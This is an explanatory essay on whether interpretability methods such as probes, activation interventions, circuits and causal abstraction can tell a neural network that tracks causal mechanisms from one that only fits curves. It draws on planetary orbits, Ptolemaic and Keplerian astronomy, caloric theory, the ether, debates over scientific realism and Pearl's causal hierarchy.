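# Can interpretability tell a model that tracks mechanisms from one that only fits curves?

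## What it means to track a mechanism

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic until the outputs match a body of data. The network's designers choose the procedure, which determines how the network produces its outputs. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out how a network does this by studying its activations, the numbers inside it as it runs.

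Two networks can predict the next move in a game, the next word, or the path of a planet equally well by different means. A model that tracks mechanisms has internal variables that represent the causes generating its data, and it computes with them in a way that matches how the causes work. A model that only fits curves predicts familiar data accurately by relying on regularities that may not hold once the causes change. Whether interpretability can tell the two apart depends on what "tracking" means. A planet is a good first case because physicists understand the causes of its motion.

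### A planet and a push

Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 in a circular orbit at distance r = 1 from its sun, in units where GM (the gravitational constant times the sun's mass) is also 1. Each orbit takes 2π, or about 6.28, units of time. Two models receive the planet's position at regular intervals and must predict the next one. The first fits an ellipse to all the positions so far and continues along it. The second uses the two latest positions to determine the planet's position and velocity, computes its acceleration due to gravity from the equation of motion d²**r**/dt² = −GM **r**/|**r**|³, and uses these to calculate the next position. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

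The two agree on the undisturbed orbit as closely as the arithmetic allows. Theorists have proved results about when accurate prediction requires a causal model, but predicting a single undisturbed orbit plainly does not require one. In a real example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) on orbits, and it predicted paths accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics.

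Now something pushes the planet along its direction of travel, and its speed rises to 1.1. Speed, distance and the semi-major axis a (half the long diameter of the ellipse) obey v² = GM(2/r − 1/a). With v² = 1.21 and r = 1, this gives a = 1/(2 − 1.21) = 1.27. The period, 2πa^(3/2), rises from 6.28 to 8.95, and the planet's greatest distance from the sun becomes 1.53. The ellipse-fitter still predicts the old circle, so half an old period after the push, it places the planet directly across the sun from where the push happened. The planet is actually 0.89 away from the predicted position, nearly the radius of the old orbit.

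A fitter that keeps its points from before the push stays wrong until the new points outweigh the old ones or the old ones drop out of its input, because it is fitting one ellipse to points from two orbits. If it discarded everything from before the push, two clean new positions would be enough to find the new ellipse. In a plane, an ellipse with the sun at one focus has three unknowns: size, elongation and orientation. The point of the push lies on both orbits, so it supplies the third position.

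The gravity-computing predictor can't anticipate the push either. When the push happens, its two latest positions still imply a speed of 1, so its error on the next position is as large as the fitter's (about 0.02, if positions arrive every 0.2 units of time). With one more position it can calculate the new velocity, and its predictions are correct from then on.

Machine-learning researchers call inputs like those in training in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically out-of-distribution. In one of their datasets, Liu and colleagues drew semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities (a measure of elongation) from 0 to 0.8. The pushed planet's new ellipse is well inside those ranges, with a semi-major axis of 1.27 and an eccentricity of 0.21. The planet's record is still out-of-distribution because it switches from one ellipse to another partway through.

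In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and did well on pictures like those it was trained on. Its makers noticed that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. In their data, photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. The network was using a heuristic, a narrow rule that gives the right answer on some inputs without following the general method. This heuristic would probably fail in a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler.

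Mitchell also describes a scale by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that sorts models by the questions they can answer. A lookup table answers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with planets on arms, can show tomorrow's positions, but not what would happen if the sun were heavier. A simulator that computes gravitational forces can show that. The ellipse-fitter has the same limit as the orrery, although someone can reset it.

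The heavier sun also shows a limit of the other predictor. If the sun's mass increases by five per cent with the original planet, the semi-major axis shrinks to 0.95 and the period to 5.72. A predictor with GM = 1 built in as a constant gets this wrong, however faithfully it computes forces, because it has no variable for the sun's mass. So a model tracks a mechanism with respect to some set of changes, and a claim that it does so is incomplete unless it specifies those changes.

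### Encoding, use, and response to change

"World model", the usual term in this debate, is too broad. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that papers can report strong progress under one reading of the term and remain incomparable under another. In the case of the planet, saying that a network has a world model could mean any of three things.

- **Encoding.** The network's activations carry the state, meaning the facts about a system that fix what it can do next. Here these are the planet's position and velocity.
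- **Use.** The network computes its prediction from that encoded state, and not from something else that happens to sit beside it.
- **Response to change.** When the world changes, the network's internal steps change as the world's do. A push alters the velocity and leaves the law of gravity alone, so the network's value for velocity should shift and its rule for gravity should not.

Philosophers have worked mostly on the first two. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria by Jacqueline Harding, who holds that activations represent a feature only if the system uses the information they carry to do its task. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about what a network represents less general. The objection is fair, because a network might use velocity to predict paths but ignore it when asked about collisions. *Language Models as Models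 of Language* (2024) matches Harding's conditions to experiments. Being able to read the feature off the activations is evidence that they carry the information. If removing that information makes performance worse, the network was using it. Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong, which researchers can test by correcting it and checking whether the answer improves.

Predicting the response to a change also requires a rule for how one state leads to the next. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes this rule as S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t)), where S is the state and A is an action or intervention. A push to the planet is an example of A, and it is a world intervention, meaning a change to the system whose behavior the network predicts.

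### The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, put encoding and use into exact form. They start from a world W and an observation function α, which turns the world into the network's input X. The network is a function f from X to an output Y. They cut it in two at some layer, so that f₁ carries the input to the activations Z at the cut and f₂ carries Z to the output. The activations contain a world model M if there is a simple function g from Z to M, and a simple function φ from the world to M, such that

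g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In words, reading the activations with g gives the same result as describing the world directly with φ. The requirement of simplicity matters because a sufficiently elaborate g could extract almost anything from almost any activations. For g, "simple" often means linear. For φ, where nobody can write the world down mathematically, Li and colleagues accept any description that a person can reasonably understand.

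Their main worked example is a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and turned out to have one neuron whose value followed the mood of the review. Beside the planet it looks like this:

| | Planet predictor | Review predictor |
|---|---|---|
| World W | Sun and planet | Reviewers and their moods |
| Observation α | Recording positions at intervals | Writing and collecting reviews |
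| Input X | List of coordinates | Text so far |
| Activations Z | Values at a middle layer | Values of the neurons |
| Model M | Position and velocity | Mood of the writer |
| Output Y | Next position | Next character |

The definition admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input. This condition is hard to satisfy. They cite a theorem by Floris Takens showing that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity from a system with an n-dimensional state already contain a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. For a three-dimensional system, seven readings are enough. A researcher who finds that copy inside a network may therefore have found only what was already in the input.

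The planet example fails the condition for a simpler reason. If the input consists of plain coordinates, velocity is approximately the difference between the last two positions divided by the time between them, which is a linear function of the input. Reading position and velocity linearly from the activations therefore shows very little. But no linear function of the coordinates gives the pull of gravity across orbits of different sizes, so if the activations contained it, it would count as learned.

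They call a world model *emergent* if no equally simple function computes M from the output either. This condition rules out unsurprising cases, such as a network trained to label the sentiment of text that represents sentiment internally.

The last condition is *causal*, and it has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the model is causally complete: the output depends on the activations only through M, so M is enough to work out the output without anything else in Z. The weak version requires M to determine only some aspect of the output. The review network meets only the weak version, because it wrote negative text when its makers held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one, but mood alone does not determine the next character. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. They expect general-purpose systems to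 have *local* models at best, which hold for a subset of world states.

This definition does not depend on how well a model performs. Li and colleagues see no point in saying that a program models tic-tac-toe if it predicts every board from a lookup table of move sequences. They also allow the equations to hold approximately, so the definition can include a network that runs partly on a world model and partly on heuristics.

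They leave the effects of actions to future work, which matters a great deal in the planet example. "Causal" in their sense refers to what the activations do to the output, not to causes in the world. Consider a network that fits ellipses and stores the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, together with the planet's place along it. Given GM, an astronomer can compute the planet's position and velocity from those numbers, or the numbers from the position and velocity. On undisturbed orbits, this network therefore encodes the state and uses it. It counts as learned, emergent and causally complete, even though it only fits curves.

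After a planet is pushed, the ellipse in the model's activations is a compromise between points from before and after the push, and the equation no longer holds. The model therefore has only a local world model, which covers undisturbed orbits but not planetary motion in general. The definition leads to this conclusion only if W includes pushed planets.

### The tools

A **probe** is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a network by hand to show what probes miss. It takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three hidden values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. It then outputs the second value and multiplies the other two by zero. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the first hidden value, even though that value does not affect the output.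 A flexible enough probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and compare the scores. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend this practice in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Even then, as Vafa and colleagues point out, several versions of the state may be readable at once, and a probe cannot show which one the network uses.

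An **activation intervention** is a change that a researcher makes to a network's internal values while it runs, to see how this affects the output. The hand-built network returns 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). It still returns 6 if a researcher overwrites the first hidden value with 100, but it returns 100 if they overwrite the middle one instead. In a trained network, an unchanged output doesn't necessarily mean that the overwritten value is unused, because a second copy of the information elsewhere can keep the output steady. Researchers can also use activation interventions to test how a model responds to change. If they overwrite the planet's encoded speed with 1.1, later predictions from a mechanism-tracking model should follow the ellipse with a = 1.27, as they would after a real push.

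A **circuit** is a part of a network that researchers identify as carrying out a particular computation. The standard example completes repeated patterns. Given A B C A B, a small transformer predicts C using two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. One head copies a record of each symbol to the next position, so the position that holds C also records that B came before it. The other head matches the final B against those records and copies C as the prediction. To check a circuit, researchers disable it to see whether the behaviour breaks, then disable everything else to see whether the behaviour continues. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, so the network may also have other routes to the same output.

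A simple algorithm is a **causal abstraction** of a network if changing a part of the algorithm and the matching part of the network changes both outputs in the same way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose this idea as a common language for most of the field's methods. Suppose we hypothesize that a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the activations that supposedly hold the partial sum 9, and paste them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network should return 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

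A trained network may only partly match a step-by-step account of the arithmetic. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to layer 4 they could locate the three numbers separately, and at layer 11 only the total. Between those layers, the account in which the network starts by adding the first two numbers was more accurate than those in which it starts with another pair, but it was still only partly accurate. An account in which the network adds all three numbers at once scored perfectly at every layer, but it hardly does more than restate the task.

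### Two questions

All of these tools are used to study what a network computes. Checking whether that computation matches the world is a separate task that requires knowledge of the world.

Evidence about the network can be very good because researchers can measure and change every value in it exactly, which, as Geiger and colleagues observe, nobody can do with weather, brains or economies. Evidence about the mechanism behind the data varies from case to case. In their main experiment, Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested two networks on logic puzzles in English whose answers came from a known algorithm. That algorithm was the mechanism, so they could compare it directly with what they found inside the networks. The network that got 88 per cent of the puzzles right had partly reproduced the algorithm's causal structure, while the one that got 46 per cent right showed no trace of it.

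In the planet example, comparing the network's computation with the real mechanism relies on centuries of astronomy. Even if a researcher proved that a network computes −**r**/|**r**|³ at every step, they would still need Newton's law of gravitation to know that this describes how planets move.

Judging the skin-lesion network requires knowledge from a different science. Probes and interventions might well show that a ruler detector pushes the verdict towards "malignant", but we can call that a shortcut only because everyone already knows that rulers have nothing to do with cancer. If a network were trained on data that no science yet explains, a researcher could map its computation just as exactly but would have no known mechanism to compare it with.

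## False theories that predicted well, and what exposed them

Some scientific theories predicted well for decades or centuries while describing the wrong mechanism. We can compare their computations with the real mechanisms because the theories are written down, so nobody has to reverse-engineer them, and later scientists discovered the mechanisms.

### Ptolemy's circles

Claudius Ptolemy worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, and his *Almagest* dominated mathematical astronomy until the sixteenth century. He put the Earth at rest and had to account for two irregularities in the planets' motion. Each planet moves along the zodiac at a varying speed, and each periodically stops, moves backwards, and then moves forward again.

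Ptolemy modelled Mars with a large circle, the deferent, which has a radius of 60 units. The centre of a smaller circle, the epicycle, travels around the deferent in 687 days. The epicycle has a radius of 39.5 units and carries the planet, which appears to move backwards when it swings around the near side. To reproduce the planet's varying speed, Ptolemy set the Earth 6 units from the deferent's centre and added a point called the equant 6 units away on the other side. The epicycle's centre moves at a constant rate as seen from the equant, so it speeds up and slows down as seen from the Earth.

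According to *The Ptolemaic universe*, a chapter in the history *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, a model with an equant predicts a planet's longitude (its position along the zodiac) to within 10 arcminutes of modern theory, even for Mars. That is about a third of the full Moon's width.

A good fit with circles is weak evidence that anything moves in circles. If we write positions in a plane as complex numbers, a point moving steadily around a circle is c·e^(iωt), where c sets the circle's size and the starting angle, and ω sets the speed. Putting circles on circles adds more terms of this kind:

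z(t) = c₁e^(iω₁t) + c₂e^(iω₂t) + c₃e^(iω₃t) + …

When the circles turn at whole-number multiples of one basic speed, in either direction, their sum is a Fourier series. With enough terms, a Fourier series can approximate any smooth, repeating path as closely as we like. Ptolemy used only one epicycle per planet, but *The Ptolemaic universe* still calls his theory ad hoc, because it explains only what he built into it and an astronomer could fit new observations by adjusting the constants. Rhodes Mill's *Ptolemy's cosmos, to scale* adjusts them with an optimiser that fits Ptolemaic circles to NASA's planetary positions.

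Ptolemy's theory predicted the Moon's direction in the sky well, but only by making its distance from Earth vary by a factor of about 1.9. The Moon's apparent width would then nearly double each month, but anyone could see that it doesn't. The actual variation is 14 per cent.

### Copernican numbers in a geocentric theory

Suppose the Sun is at the origin, the Earth is at **e** and Mars is at **m**, and both orbits are circles. From the Earth, Mars lies in the direction **m** − **e**, which is **m** + (−**e**). The vector **m** turns once in 687 days, and −**e**, which points from the Earth to the Sun, turns once a year. So Mars as seen from the Earth does move on a small circle, the Earth's orbit, carried by a large one, Mars's orbit.

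An observer sees only directions, which stay the same if both circles grow or shrink by the same factor. Ptolemy set the large circle's radius to 60, so the small circle's radius for Mars has to be 60 times the ratio of the Earth's orbit to Mars's. Kepler's third law gives that ratio from the two periods as (365.25/687)^(2/3) = 0.656. Ptolemy's value is 39.5/60 = 0.658. For Jupiter, which orbits in 11.86 years, the law gives 1/11.86^(2/3) = 0.192, and Ptolemy's value is 11.5/60 = 0.192.

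| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle (deferent = 60) | Ptolemy's ratio | Modern ratio of the orbits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 39.5 | 0.658 | 0.656 | +0.3% |
| Jupiter | 11.5 | 0.192 | 0.192 | −0.3% |
| Saturn | 6.53 | 0.109 | 0.105 | +3.9% |
| Venus | 43.17 | 0.719 | 0.723 | −0.5% |

The circles swap roles for Venus because its orbit is smaller than the Earth's. The epicycle is Venus's own orbit, and the deferent is the Earth's.

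A researcher who probed Ptolemy's theory for the ratio of the Earth's orbital radius to Mars's would find it to within 0.3 per cent. They would also find the direction of the Sun, because the line from the epicycle's centre to Mars stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the mean Sun (where the Sun would be if it moved at a steady rate). They might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the theory has the Earth going around the Sun.

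The ratio appears in Ptolemy's model because any model that gets the angles right must contain it. *The Ancient Values of the Planetary Parameters of Venus and Mercury* (Duke, 2002) shows how simple the calculation is for Venus. The planet's greatest angular distance from the Sun averages about 46.2 degrees, and 60 × sin 46.2° = 43.3, which is almost exactly the radius of Ptolemy's epicycle. By the standard of Li and colleagues, such a ratio hardly counts as learned, because it is a simple function of the input.

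Ptolemy's theory has no moving Earth, so the Earth's yearly motion appears in it six times, in the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the deferents of Venus and Mercury, and the circle of the Sun. Nothing in the theory relates the sizes of these circles. If we rescale each planet's circles so that every copy of the Earth's orbit has a radius of 1, the deferents of Mars and Jupiter have radii of 1.52 and 5.22. The modern values for their distances from the Sun, relative to the Earth's, are 1.52 and 5.20. Ptolemy's constants therefore contained the proportions of the solar system, but he had no reason to look for them.

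The phases of Venus, not better longitudes, exposed the error in Ptolemy's theory. In that theory, the centre of Venus's epicycle stays in line with the Sun as seen from Earth. Ptolemy placed the whole epicycle nearer to us than the Sun, so Venus should always appear as a crescent. If he had placed it beyond the Sun, Venus should always appear nearly full. Galileo saw both phases through his telescope in 1610, so neither placement could be right.

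The phases of Venus did not rule out Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. The distances and angles among the Sun, the Earth and the planets are always the same as in Copernicus's system, so no observation of the planets' positions or phases could separate the two. Astronomers had to look to the stars, which should appear to shift over the year if the Earth moves. In the 1720s James Bradley found a shift caused by the Earth's velocity, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured one caused by its change of position.

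Putting the Sun at the center did not guarantee good predictions either. Physics Today (2011) plots the errors of the Prutenic Tables, which Erasmus Reinhold computed from Copernicus's theory. In 1593 the tables' position for Mars was off by nearly 5 degrees, or nearly ten times the apparent width of the Moon.

### Kepler's substitute for Mars

Before Johannes Kepler arrived at the ellipse, he modelled the orbit of Mars as a circle around the Sun with an equant. Ptolemy had put the circle's centre exactly halfway between the Earth and the equant. Kepler instead fitted the centre's position to observations, and it came out closer to the equant than to the Sun. The model gave Mars's longitudes to about 2 arcminutes. He called it his vicarious hypothesis because it stood in for the true theory he did not yet have.

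Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) finds that the best division for longitudes is 5:3, close to Kepler's own. We can see why from the algebra. Let e be the eccentricity of the real orbit, and let M be the angle that Mars would have covered since its closest approach to the Sun if it moved at a constant rate. On the real ellipse, the angle seen from the Sun is ahead of M by

2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M + smaller terms.

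On a circle of radius 1 whose equant is 2e from the Sun and whose centre is s from the Sun, it is ahead by

2e sin M + e·s·sin 2M + smaller terms.

The two agree if s = (5/4)e. That leaves (3/4)e between the centre and the equant, which is the 5:3 division.

The centre of the real orbit is only e from the Sun, though, so the vicarious circle is misplaced by e/4. For Mars (e = 0.093), that is 2.3 per cent of the orbit's radius, and the circle gets Mars's distance from the Sun wrong by up to that much. Longitudes seen from the Sun can't reveal this error, but latitudes seen from the Earth can, because Mars's height above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit looks larger when Mars is nearer to us.

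When Kepler moved the centre back to the halfway point to correct the distances, he made the longitudes less accurate. With s = e, the second term falls short by (e²/4) sin 2M, which for Mars reaches 7.5 arcminutes. Kepler's Discovery, a website about his work, describes how he checked the corrected model against 12 observations and found errors of up to 8 arcminutes. He remarked that Ptolemy had never claimed to be accurate below 10 arcminutes. The error would therefore have gone unnoticed in the ancient data, but Tycho's observations were accurate enough to reveal it.

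Kepler then found that Mars's distances from the Sun did not fit a circular orbit. He worked out three of them from observation, in units where the Earth's distance is 100,000. Kepler's Discovery reports that the distances on a circular orbit were too large by 380, 783 and 789 units, or up to half a per cent. At first he thought he had made a mistake.

If researchers score a network only on angles, it can predict them well and still get distances wrong, as the vicarious hypothesis did. Neither the training loss nor the test score measures errors in distance.

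### Caloric and the speed of sound

In the decades around 1800, many physicists believed that heat is a fluid, caloric, whose particles repel one another. They thought a body could hold caloric in a free form that raised its temperature or a latent form that did not. They also thought caloric could not be created or destroyed.

Newton's formula for the speed of sound, based on the pressure and density of air, gives 282.42 metres per second at 6 degrees, but members of the French Academy had measured 337.18. In *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, read to the Academy in 1816, Laplace used caloric to explain the gap. He argued that squeezing air drives latent caloric into its free form, which warms the air and makes it push back harder. In a sound wave, the squeezing happens too fast for the heat to leak away. Laplace therefore multiplied Newton's speed by √γ, where γ is the specific heat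 of air at constant pressure divided by its specific heat at constant volume.

Laplace estimated γ at 1.5 from two colleagues' heat measurements, which raised the predicted speed to about 345 m/s. He also calculated γ from the measured speed, which gives (337.18/282.42)² = 1.425, and suggested that this might be the most accurate way to find it. The modern value is 1.40, and physicists still use his formula.

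In 1824 Sadi Carnot derived an even more durable result from caloric theory. He thought caloric drove a steam engine by falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, as water drives a mill, with none of it lost. If some engine got more work from a given fall of caloric than a reversible engine does, it could run the reversible engine backwards, return all the caloric to the boiler, and have work left over. Repeating this would supply work forever, which is impossible, so no engine working between two temperatures can beat a reversible one. The theorem is true, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson later proved it without caloric. But Carnot was wrong that all the heat leaving the boiler reaches the condenser, because an engine turns some of it into work. Between 500 and 300 kelvin, an engine can convert up to 40 per cent of its heat, in which case only 60 of every 100 units that leave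 the boiler reach the condenser.

Count Rumford had reported evidence against caloric theory as early as 1798. He used horses to turn a brass cannon against a fixed, blunt steel borer, and the friction boiled a tank of water in about two and a half hours. The metal gave off heat for as long as the horses walked, which would be strange if it were releasing a stored fluid. This one experiment did not end the theory, since Laplace and Carnot had their successes after it. In the 1840s, James Joule used falling weights to drive paddles in water and found that about 772 foot-pounds of work warmed a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. If work makes heat at a fixed rate, the quantity of heat is not conserved.

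Measurements of the speed of sound could not have shown that heat is not an indestructible fluid. Hardly any heat enters or leaves the air during one vibration, so a theory that treats heat as such a fluid predicts the same speed as one that doesn't. Their predictions differ for friction and engines, where work turns into heat or heat into work.

### The ether and the bright spot

Augustin Fresnel held that light is a wave in the ether, an elastic medium supposed to fill space. When he entered a French Academy competition in 1818, Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, showed that the theory predicted a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow, which he thought absurd. François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot.

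The spot appears because every point on the disc's rim is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the waves that pass the rim arrive there in step. If the disc has a radius of 1 millimetre and the screen is 1 metre behind it, the paths from the nearest and farthest points of the rim to a point half a millimetre from the centre differ by a thousandth of a millimetre, or about two wavelengths of green light. That difference is enough for the waves from around the rim to largely cancel.

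This was a prediction in the strongest sense, because nobody had used the spot to build the theory. But the ether does not exist. Problems appeared when physicists applied the theory to moving bodies. If the Earth travels through an ether, light should take slightly different times to cover the same distance along and across the Earth's direction of travel. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley expected this difference to shift the pattern in their instrument by 0.4 of a fringe, but they found less than a twentieth of that shift. Einstein's 1905 theory required no medium.

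### What predictive success is evidence for

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. The best-known argument for this view is Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument, that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists a dozen theories that succeeded although their central terms refer to nothing, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, caloric and the optical ether. Laudan thought there were half a dozen such theories for every successful one whose entities do exist. He also pointed to theories that were right about what exists but did badly for decades. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move did badly for some thirty years, and atomic theories for much longer.

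Laudan's list is weak support for the pessimistic induction, the argument philosophers usually draw from it that most successful theories of the past were false, so today's probably are too. The list isn't a random sample, and humoral medicine never had evidence like that for modern physiology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes how Moti Mizrahi tried to do better by picking 40 theories at random from a collection of 124. Scientists still accepted 72 per cent of the 40. Brad Wray replies to arguments of this type that someone in 1890 could have said the same about the theories of 1890. Norton, in *Realism*, objects that the pessimistic induction discounts the evidence for every present theory without examining any of it.

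The encyclopedia also describes a base-rate problem for both Putnam and Laudan. Suppose that 20 theories in 1,000 are true and all 20 succeed, while 5 per cent of the 980 false ones succeed by luck. Then 49 false theories succeed, so only 20 of the 69 successful theories, or 29 per cent, are true. Success is still good evidence here, since it raises the probability that a theory is true from 2 per cent to 29 per cent. But neither Putnam nor Laudan can say how likely a successful theory is to be true without knowing what share of all theories are true. For neural networks, the corresponding base rate is the share of trained networks that track mechanisms, which nobody knows.

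Bas van Fraassen rejects the demand for an explanation of science's success. *The Scientific Image* (1980) argues that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. He considers science's success no more miraculous than the survival of well-adapted animals, because scientists discard the theories that fail. Training selects networks in much the same way, so a network's accuracy on familiar data needs no deeper explanation. But selection on past data does not explain success in predicting something new, such as the bright spot.

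Critics also object to where van Fraassen draws the line between observable and unobservable. Limiting belief to what humans can see with the naked eye seems arbitrary, especially since empirical adequacy already covers observable things that nobody has looked at. This makes it a much stronger property than agreement with recorded observations. By van Fraassen's definition, Ptolemy's theory was never empirically adequate, because it got the phases of Venus wrong and anyone close enough could have seen them. It agreed only with the observations people had recorded, and a high score on a test set shows the same weaker kind of agreement.

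Most realists have responded to Laudan by defending only parts of successful theories. Stathis Psillos argues that a theory's success supports only the parts responsible for it, and that later theories kept those parts. He holds that Laplace's success with caloric theory required the claim that a quick compression traps heat in the air, but not the claim that heat is a substance. Peter Vickers has since made the criterion more precise. If an assumption contributes to a success only by implying a weaker assumption that would be enough, the success supports only the weaker one.

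Hasok Chang disagrees about the history. In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003), he argues that beliefs about material caloric were central to the theory's successes, and that a claim's survival would not make it true anyway. Laplace's paper gives some support to both Chang and Psillos. Laplace reached the answer by thinking about latent caloric and the repulsion between molecules of air, but the formula itself contains only a ratio of specific heats. Kyle Stanford objects more generally that realists use today's theory to decide both which old claims were true and which were responsible for a theory's success, so the two lists are bound to match. Psillos replies that we can often identify the responsible claims without hindsight, as Einstein did when he took Newton's law of attraction as the source of Newton's successes.

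John Worrall defends less of an old theory than Psillos does. According to his structural realism, only a theory's mathematical structure survives, and we should believe only that structure. His main example, which he took from Henri Poincaré, is Fresnel's equations for reflected light. For light that meets glass of refractive index 1.5 head-on, they give a reflected wave with (1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1) = 0.2 of the incoming amplitude, or 4 per cent of the incoming energy. Fresnel derived the equations for an ether, but they also follow from Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields. Votsis and Schurz (2011), in *A Frame Theoretic Analysis of Two Rival Conceptions of Heat*, checked which claims about caloric survived into the kinetic theory of heat, and their findings also favour Worrall's view.

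In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman found a flaw in theories that claim only structure. Suppose a theory claims only that some relation links four hidden things in a chain. Any four things satisfy this, because we can always list them in some order and call that the relation. So a purely structural claim that fits the observations adds almost nothing except the number of hidden things. To avoid this, the structural realist has to say which relations count as real, and that takes more than structure. Li and colleagues face a similar danger when they read a world model from a network's activations, so they require the function that reads it to be simple.

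Stanford's own argument is that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could conceive of when their evidence supported another, which nobody had thought of, just as well. Physicists of Fresnel's time, for example, never considered that light waves might not need a medium. The encyclopedia responds that this is alarming only if the unknown theory would overturn the present one. We have less to fear if it would keep most of what we now believe, as Einstein's theory of gravity kept Newton's law as a limiting case.

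### Ptolemaic networks and Ptolemaic interpreters

Like Ptolemy's astronomy, a neural network can predict well while treating one thing as six separate things, even if true quantities can be read from inside it. This is a practical matter because researchers have trained transformers on planetary orbits, and some of these models are more like Kepler's while others are more like Newton's.

An account of a circuit is also a theory, and it can predict a network's outputs from parts the network does not have, as Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of planets from epicycles. If the account misses some cases and the interpreter keeps adding components to cover them, the network may not have those components either. More than one explanation may pass the same tests.

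Interpretability researchers can test whether a network depends on one of its parts by deleting that part and running the network again. Historians can't run a test like this on Laplace, so Psillos and Chang can argue indefinitely about whether he needed the idea of caloric to find the formula.

Researchers can also test whether a network uses the same Earth position to predict every planet. Suppose a network predicts where the planets appear in our sky, and a probe finds the direction of the Sun in its activations. At a moment when Mars and Jupiter are both opposite the Sun, researchers can rotate the encoded direction by 10 degrees, as if the Earth had moved that far along its orbit. If the network uses one Earth position for both planets, its prediction for Mars should shift by about 18 degrees and its prediction for Jupiter by about 2.4. If Mars shifts by 18 degrees and Jupiter doesn't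 move, the encoded direction is acting as an epicycle for Mars alone.

This test would not distinguish a Copernican network from a Tychonic one, because both would pass by using a single line between the Earth and the Sun for every planet. Ptolemy also told his readers what each circle stood for, whereas a network has no labels. A researcher has to guess what its values might represent before testing the guess, and Stanford's worry applies to the guesses nobody has made.

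## What theory says about when good prediction requires a causal model

Ptolemy and Laplace made good predictions from wrong mechanisms, but a few historical cases can't show how general this is or what kind of success would rule it out. Researchers have proved that passive observations almost never settle what causes what, however many there are. They have also proved that if an agent copes with enough changes to its surroundings, or reaches enough long-term goals, its behaviour must carry information about how those surroundings work.

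### Two lamps

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are each on half the time and match 80 per cent of the time. This would happen if they were wired so that X switched at random and Y copied it with probability 0.8. It would also happen if Y switched at random and X copied it with the same probability.

The best guess of Y from X is that the two match, which is right 80 per cent of the time under either wiring. More observations won't distinguish the wirings, because each combination of on and off is equally common under both.

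Now suppose someone forces X on. If X drives Y, then Y is on with probability 0.8. If Y drives X, forcing X does not affect Y, which is on with probability 0.5. Pearl writes forcing X on as do(X = 1), so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability that Y is on when X is observed to be on, is 0.8 in both cases.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

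*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the lamp example is typical. It describes a system with a structural causal model, in which a function sets each variable's value from its direct causes and some random outside influences. We can use such a model to answer questions at three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl called seeing, doing and imagining. For the lamps, the questions are what we can infer about Y from seeing X, what happens to Y if we force X on, and whether Y would have been on if X had been off, given that both were in fact on.

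By the theorem, complete data at one level leave some questions at the next level up unanswered for almost all structural causal models. "Almost all" means that exceptions exist, but a model whose mechanisms were drawn at random would have probability zero of being one. In the other direction, complete data at a higher level always determine the answers at the levels below. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes this move down as a kind of projection. Many causal models can share one set of statistics, just as many objects can cast the same shadow.

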